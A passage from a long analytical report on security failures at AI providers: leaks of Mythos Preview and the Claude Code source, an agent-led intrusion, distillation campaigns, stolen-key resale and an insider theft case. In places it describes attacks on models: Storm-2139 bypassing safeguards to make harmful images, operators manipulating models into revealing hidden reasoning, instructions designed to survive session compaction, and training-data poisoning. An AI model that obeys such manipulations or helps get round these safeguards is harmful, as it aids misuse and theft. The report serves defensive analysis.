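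The exposure gave outsiders the name of the model and a description of its abilities, but no way to use it. It probably didn't help the Discord group much, since Anthropic announced the name itself on the morning the group needed it. But every other interested party, including foreign intelligence services, could learn from it that Anthropic had a new model worth looking for.

On 31 March Anthropic published far more by mistake when it released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding agent, on npm, a public registry from which many users install it. The release included a source map, a file that links the compact code a computer runs to the readable code that programmers wrote. Readers could use it to find more than 512,000 lines of the readable code in nearly 2,000 files, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic withdrew the version, but a public copy of the code on GitHub was soon copied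 82,000 times.

The code was for the harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and limits what it may do. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Nolan (2026) considers this leak potentially more damaging than the draft announcement, because some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness and a competitor could study the code to improve its own product. Readers quickly published descriptions of how Claude Code manages its memory in long sessions and coordinates several agents, and how one feature lets it keep working in the background without being asked.

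They also found one of Anthropic's defences against distillation. Claude Code can insert descriptions of fake tools into its requests to spoil the data for a competitor who collects the traffic to train a model. This defence works best while it is secret, because a competitor who has read the code can look for the fake tools and remove them.

The security company Straiker warned that attackers could now use the leaked code to study how data flows through Claude Code, and design malicious instructions that survive when the program condenses a long session. Others exploited the excitement by posting what looked like copies of the code, with password-stealing programs hidden in them.

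Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. No model weights were exposed. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the usual safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If the safeguards were in place and still let the file through, they weren't good enough, particularly since an early version of Claude Code had leaked its source in a similar way in February 2025. A simple automatic check that refuses to publish any package containing a source map would have prevented the second leak.

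By coincidence, attackers had also tampered with axios on 31 March. Axios is a popular third-party npm package that handles web requests, and Claude Code relied on it. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during about three hours that night may also have installed a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

### Lapses at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2026, when a menu in its coding tool, Codex, briefly offered some paying users unreleased models. Miller lists GPT-5.5 among them, along with several code-named models, such as "arcanine", and reports that developers tried GPT-5.5 before the menu disappeared. These outsiders did not even need to guess, because the menu listed the models. Miller's account is a short item on an investment news site, but if it is accurate, OpenAI also failed, at least for a while, to check which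 users could request which models. The consequences were milder because OpenAI was not holding GPT-5.5 back as too dangerous for the public.

OpenAI has also been affected by a breach at a supplier. In November 2025 it told customers that an attacker had got into Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, and had exported information about some API users, including names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that the attacker had not obtained passwords, API keys or the contents of chats, and it stopped using Mixpanel. An attacker could still use the names and email addresses to trick API users into giving up their keys.

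Nolan gives examples from outside the AI industry. Late in 2025 Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. Anthropic made almost the same error with its source map. Google has accidentally put internal documents at public addresses.

This evidence is a poor basis for ranking the providers. Journalists had more reason to look for lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, because it had just described its own model as dangerous. OpenAI drew a different kind of attention in October 2026, when the authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at its San Francisco office.

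### Another supplier, another way in

In October a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems by exploiting vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic had bought from another company. In less than 12 hours, the agents had reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages on Slack. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays this account, which Cathedral and Anthropic gave to the Washington Post.

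Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had not accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

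Cathedral sells cybersecurity to federal agencies and investors value it at $1.4 billion, so it gains from a dramatic story, while Anthropic gains if the incident seems minor. But they agree on how the agents got in, which complicates the lesson of April. The agents exploited software flaws that a model like Mythos Preview might well have found beforehand if the supplier had let someone run it on the code. Anthropic's own software apparently withstood the agents for days, while the supplier's failed within hours. If that is right, AI for cyber defence may be working on the code that a provider controls, and attackers are getting in through suppliers' code instead.

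Anthropic's monitoring also seems to have worked better than in April, when the Discord group had access for two weeks. Anthropic said it flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. The comparison is a little unfair, since agents breaking into personnel records are easier to detect than a contractor asking for a website. And a "limited set" of Slack messages and meeting transcripts may not be a trivial loss for an AI provider, because research secrets can fit into one message.

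### A basic failure, an inevitable one, or a contained one?

Anthropic was trying to restrict the use of Mythos Preview, but in the April incident the group could use the model from a vendor's environment. Containing the intruders there therefore did not protect the model they had come for. Anthropic presented the incident as a problem in the vendor's environment that had not spread, which may be accurate as a description of its network. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, whom Alger quotes, also saw no compromise of Anthropic's core systems and called the incident "a boundary failure between trusted environments".

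Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, was much harsher. She said the outsiders' quick entry, with "such an unsophisticated attempt", was a humiliation for a company that presents itself as the responsible one. She conceded to Hart that no company is ever completely secure and that people are often the weakest link. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry had been dealing with such problems for 20 years. The timing supports their criticism, because the Mercor breach was public before the launch, so Anthropic had reason to expect that strangers knew how it named its models.

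*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people probably had access through the companies in Glasswing, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. His general point is hard to dispute. If each of 2,000 users had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

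Lindner's argument doesn't explain what happened in April well, though. The group got in on the first day, before the number of users could matter, through a contractor that evaluates models. Nobody has suggested that a Glasswing partner was careless. The argument does give a provider good reason to expect leaks and to prepare for them by monitoring who uses the model and quickly cutting off unauthorised users, but Anthropic seems to have done neither. Hüsch's reading therefore fits the known facts best. The damage was small, mostly because of who the intruders happened to be.

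Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argues that if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, the lapse was colossal, and if the lapse was no big deal, Anthropic has exaggerated the danger. This argument is weak, because Anthropic's carelessness doesn't make the model less dangerous, and AISI and Mozilla had their own evidence of what it could do. More usefully, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace told Alger that attackers don't need this particular system, only one that is capable enough. That lowers the stakes of any single leak.

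Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. His only evidence was the ease of the break-in. One member of the group had a contractor's permissions. A foreign intelligence agency would have had to recruit or plant such a person, but agencies do that routinely. There is no public evidence that any state used Mythos Preview in this way, but the Discord group's access became public only because one of the people involved talked to a reporter, which a spy would not have done.

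## Distillation campaigns: copying a model's abilities through its own service

The Discord group used Mythos Preview to build websites. A competitor with the same access could have saved the model's answers and trained its own model on them, which is called distillation. The models that providers sell to the public also give answers good enough to train on, so distillers don't need a secret model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all accused Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation.

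### From prompts to a trained model

Distillation starts with a list of prompts. A company that wants its model to get better at fixing bugs, for example, needs many thousands of bugs from many kinds of program, preferably with tests that show whether a fix works. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that finding good prompts is often the hardest part, and that typical collections contain about a million prompts.

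The distilling company sends prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It also wants the reasoning the teacher writes out before answering, because this shows how to reach the answer. OpenAI and Google hide the raw reasoning from users, so distillers look for other ways to get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

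The company then filters what it has collected. It can discard refusals and duplicates, run the tests, and keep only the fixes that pass. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text one token at a time, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The student may learn the teacher's phrasing along with its skills, which is how Lambert explains why some Chinese models generate text identifying themselves as Claude.

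A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The teacher can both write the tasks and score the attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

Much distillation is legitimate. Providers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they also distil models that other companies have released openly. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that started fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, with data from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this legally.

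### What distillation can and can't transfer

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities they never thought to look for. A student model learns only from the prompts its makers chose, so one trained on a million bug fixes won't learn much chemistry. Its makers also need a decent model to start from, and the computers and engineers to train it.

Copying a model through its API usually captures only part of the information the model computes about each answer. In the original form of distillation, described by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean in 2015, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 3%, and the student is trained to match both numbers. Training reduces −Σ p(v) log q(v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary,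 p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. An API usually returns only the chosen token, so the sum shrinks to one term, −log q(Canberra). That term doesn't show that Sydney came second, which the student's makers can find out only by sending the same prompt many times.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, describes two practical difficulties with distillation. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, because that requires the student to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power.

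Still, when a company is far behind, a small amount of data from a leading model can greatly improve its own model. A model can also outperform the one it was distilled from. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from early versions of Opus.

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This seems right, because the student model's makers have little reason to keep the teacher's refusals in their training data, and the student can't learn classifiers like Fable 5's from the teacher's answers. The makers could, however, add their own safeguards.

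### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It gave these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
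| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The three companies made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long this took, but it gave dates for a later campaign. In a letter to two US senators, it said that people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 1,150 exchanges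 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer using a coding agent can easily exceed.

Limits on individual accounts therefore can't stop such a campaign. To hold Alibaba's alleged campaign to a million exchanges, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to 40 exchanges in six weeks, and few honest customers would pay for so little use. Some accounts were busier than average, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

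Anthropic detected the accounts because they resembled one another. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also received variations of ordinary prompts, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It identified the companies partly through IP addresses and other details attached to the requests. Some details led to individual DeepSeek researchers, and others matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. This work depends mostly on keeping good records of who pays for which account and comparing them.

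Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. But Alibaba's alleged campaign began two months after Anthropic announced its improved defences, and it was larger than the earlier three combined.

Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether it blamed the right actors. It says other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

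### Stolen keys: the case of Storm-2139

Other people want only to use a model, and some of them steal existing accounts instead of opening false ones. Microsoft calls one such group Storm-2139. Its members collected credentials that Microsoft's customers had left publicly exposed, and used them to get into Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. They bypassed the safeguards and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued, obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

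Stolen credentials are in some ways easier to deal with than distillation campaigns. The rightful owner may notice a strange bill, and the provider can compare new activity with the owner's past use. Usage limits on individual accounts also help, because resellers want to get as much use as possible out of each stolen key. Once the provider cancels a key, its buyers lose access to the model, whereas a distiller who loses an account can keep training for years on the answers already collected.

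### The American advisory and its evidence

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the companies' model development, "not merely a supplement".

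The companies allegedly sent requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, and aggregators, which offer many models in one place and automatically obscure who is asking. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get around the providers' geographic restrictions. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

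The agencies recommended three actions:

1. Look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include heavy use of a cheap subscription, a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less to them.
3. Share information between providers, cloud companies and aggregators, because each of them may see only a small part of a campaign.

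The accusations are unusually specific, but some conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original V3 or R1, and both came out after the period the agencies give. At most three of the twelve (GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini) existed when R1 came out. The list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released a few months before R1 that would have been the obvious one to distill.

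DeepSeek kept using the name V3 for updated versions until December 2025, so GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 might have contributed to one of those. The same can't be true of R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025. Perhaps the agencies took a list of every American model that DeepSeek had queried and attached the list to DeepSeek's two best-known releases.

This doesn't clear DeepSeek. OpenAI's first accusation, in January 2025, concerned its own models, some of which were available early enough. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and close the accounts involved, but it declined to give Fortune any evidence about DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The agencies' claims still warrant caution where nothing else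 supports them.

The agencies also say the $5.6 million training cost that helped make DeepSeek famous is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report on V3 that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The case of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, has a similar timing problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote a few days later that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. The agencies repeated this accusation and spoke of "significant" Fable 5 data. But Fable 5 had been available for only about three days in June and two weeks in July, and Lambert thinks that Fable 5 probably had no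 effect on K3. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new version of Claude shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day, so Moonshot may well have had Fable 5 data, but it had very little time to train on it.

One of the models that Moonshot supposedly distilled is gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI publishes its weights for anyone to use, so distilling it is a poor example of stealing capabilities.

### China's replies

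The Chinese government rejected the accusations without addressing the details. The day after the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's AI came from "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and asked the US to stop making false allegations (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026, official transcript).

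China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on the same day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that model developers use all over the world, and said that US companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The spokesperson accused American companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies. The ministry had made some of the same points about K3 in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), where it also said that the US had ignored how little time separated the Chinese and American releases. That objection is reasonable in the case of Fable 5.

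The companies themselves said even less. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, pointed out that neither the ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, any of the six companies had disputed the details of the accusations. Their silence is only weak evidence against them, because a company with a good defence might also prefer to leave the matter to its government. But DeepSeek could easily have disputed the dates for V3 and R1, and it doesn't seem to have done so.

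### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary competition?

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic's also exclude China. Opening thousands of accounts under false pretences may also be fraud. But an American company would find it hard to enforce its terms against a company in China, particularly one that bought access through several intermediaries.

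Distillation is not clearly theft, because the provider sold the answers and still has its model. US copyright law offers the provider little help, since it protects only works with a human author. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning looks more like taking a trade secret, because the provider deliberately withholds it. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), by analysts at the University of Virginia, considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had stolen any weights and called the acceptability of distillation ambiguous. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026.

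The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common practice. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers in the US worried a lot about the terms of service in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider took action against the smaller developers. The terms seem to be meant more for use against serious rivals than for enforcement against everyone.

The ministry's charge of double standards is less convincing. Thinking Machines learned from a model that Moonshot gave away, whereas Moonshot, if Anthropic is right, used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to learn from a model that Anthropic had refused to sell to it. The White House made roughly this distinction in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, in the same week that he accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

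Oddly, this line allows American developers to train on Kimi, which may itself have been trained on Claude's outputs, but not to train a competing model on Claude directly. Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, would like American providers to offer a lawful way to train competing models on theirs.

### How much of the rivals' progress does distillation explain?

The US agencies think distillation is central, and Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Anthropic uses this claim to defend export controls on chips. It argues that if Chinese progress comes from copying, that progress doesn't show the controls have failed, and that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. Anthropic has always supported the controls, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

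Lambert's estimate is much lower. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, about enough for a small experiment by a team that the rest of the company may not have known about. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, their combined total was roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion that Lambert and his colleagues used for the supervised fine-tuning of their open model Olmo 3. The two companies' data could noticeably improve a model, but he doubts that it was crucial.

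Lambert also expects distillation to matter less over time. It helps most in fine-tuning, which accounts for a shrinking share of a model's final performance as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Open models are also now good enough to serve as teachers. Lambert builds open models and would lose something if governments restricted them, but he gives technical reasons that other researchers can check, which the agencies mostly don't do.

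Anthropic's count is also incomplete, because it covers only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected and attributed. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, September 2026) summarises the agencies' claim that Z.AI alone had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks, presumably because the provider sees only ordinary customer use.

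The best evidence would come from blocking distillation. In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of companies that depend on distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The newsletter Interconnected expects only a temporary setback for some labs, with independent labs suffering more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Lambert will have been more or less right if American providers close most of the routes to distillation and the gap between American and Chinese models barely changes over the following year.

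For now his view seems better supported. Distillation probably saved some of these companies months of work on particular skills, especially coding and tool use, but they still had to build the rest of the model themselves.

### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence is to make accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that distillers had exploited most often. Students and small companies use the same routes to get cheap access, so they will face more paperwork too.

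Altering the answers is more troubling, because it punishes people without telling them. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 22,500 distillers and 100,000 honest customers. More than four in five of the people who receive subtly worse answers will have done nothing wrong. (These numbers are invented, and comparing groups of accounts should produce fewer mistakes than judging each one separately.)

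Customers can complain if their account is closed, but if they receive a slightly wrong piece of code, they may never find out why it failed. Distillers may be more likely to notice, since the US agencies say they run sophisticated checks on answer quality to detect this kind of countermeasure. Anthropic says it is working on ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it has not shown that this is possible.

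OffSeq, a website that tracks security threats, reports that the agencies also recommend differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to a model's outputs. This is a strange choice, because differential privacy protects individual records in a model's training data, such as one patient's file, whereas a distiller wants the model's general skills.

Providers rely most on hiding their models' reasoning to defend against distillation, and distillers have worked hard to get around this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that the company stopped a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, which had begun by early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

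In October the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's API that had a similar effect. It involved compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one model to another. They could then read raw reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026). Unlike the account networks, this was a product design flaw that OpenAI could fix without knowing who its customers were.

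OpenAI has since reported that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The API now also discards the reasoning that follows an earlier message if a user edits that message. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents exact reasoning as a particular danger for cyber safety. In its experiments on coding and defensive security, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

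O'Shei, who writes about running AI agents, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. OpenAI can still monitor the reasoning, but it doesn't know what each customer wanted the agent to do. Summaries are a compromise, since they show roughly what the agent is doing and make poorer training data, but they may leave out a sentence that would have worried the customer.

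## Theft of research secrets by insiders: the Google case of Linwei Ding

An employee of an AI provider can copy internal documents on how to build and train its models. A rival that only distils those models, learning from their answers, has to work this out for itself. In the best-documented case at an AI provider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. A jury convicted him on 14 counts in January 2026. The judge later threw out seven of them, and Ding is appealing against the rest.

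### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, data centres where thousands of chips work together to train and serve models such as Gemini. He helped make graphics chips (GPUs) run machine learning efficiently. Like the contractor in the Mythos incident, he started with legitimate access. His job allowed him to read confidential documents about the supercomputers' hardware and software and the models that ran on them.

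Most of the public detail comes from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the prosecutors had to describe Google's security and had reason to present it favorably. Google logged employees' file transfers and had a system for detecting data leaving its network. It restricted the most sensitive documents to people whose work related to them, and limited the network access of staff travelling in China. It also alerted its security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use in another.

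Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection. Presumably a pasted note doesn't carry the original file's name or labels, so a monitoring system that looks for those would miss it. Uploading to Google's own cloud may also have helped, since Google's staff probably send a lot of data there.

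At a hearing in June 2026, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, or about 25 documents a week for a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

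Google first noticed one of Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he sent more files from China to a second personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave the company. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. That same day, at Ding's request, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office to make it look as if he was there.

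Google already had records of the earlier uploads, but it searched them only three weeks later, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He must therefore have done so after signing the statement. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

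Google missed the theft twice. Its systems recorded a year of uploads, but either they alerted no one or no one acted on the alerts. When Google later caught Ding uploading files, it accepted his signed statement without checking his past activity. The second mistake is harder to excuse, because that check needed no new technology and quickly found the earlier uploads once Google tried it.

### Plans for a supercomputer

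The trade secrets in the case fell into seven categories. Three covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, along with the machines that hold them and the software that manages them. Two covered its GPU systems, and two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None included model weights, so nobody could have used the secrets to run Gemini.

Training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the network is slow or the software assigns the work badly, expensive chips sit idle. A rival with Google's documents could avoid much trial and error and get more training out of the same number of chips. That would be especially useful to a Chinese company that can't freely buy the best American chips. One Zhisuan document described Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade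 it".

American companies would have found the documents useful too. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

The documents alone would not have been enough to build a working supercomputer. Copying the TPU would require a factory able to make it, and a start-up would need far more engineers and money than Zhisuan seems to have had. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone built anything from the files.

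### Theft, but not espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft of trade secrets and one count of economic espionage for each category of secret. The espionage charges required them to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it, but not that a government had sponsored the theft. The defence argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes Ding's lawyer as telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee". The jury convicted him on every count.

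The espionage convictions failed mainly because of timing. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power, and Zhisuan planned to sell to state bodies. But the thefts on which prosecutors had based their case ended in April 2023, and this evidence came from the last few months of that year. Judge Vince Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

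On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had developed an intent in late 2023 to "make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government.

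The theft convictions stood. Chhabria had written in June that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)).

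The US government kept treating the case as a matter of foreign policy even after the acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* while his appeal was pending. Hess (2026) put the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at five in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

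### Secrets small enough to remember

Ding copied 14,000 pages, and his uploads left records, which made him easy to catch in one respect. If an employee had instead memorised the five best ideas in those pages, there would have been no such records to find.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard a research secret is to protect: its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product's behavior. A provider can keep weights on servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't do the same with a training method that dozens of researchers have to read, discuss and change every week.

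The study identifies 44 ways of stealing research secrets. It takes 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights and adds six:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing someone out in a seemingly innocent conversation, known as elicitation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

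Most of these methods would be useless for stealing several terabytes of weights, but they may be good enough to capture a diagram or a few lines of code. Some indirect methods work surprisingly well. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated slightly as people talked. The alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room would have been much simpler.

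Elicitation is perhaps the hardest to prevent. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and over dinner, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The person asking may be a spy, a competitor or just a curious researcher.

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it had lost no customer data and believed the intruder was a private individual. That reasoning gives too little weight to what researchers tell each other in a forum, including which experiments failed, because a rival can save a lot of computing power by not repeating them.

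### RAND's measures for research secrets

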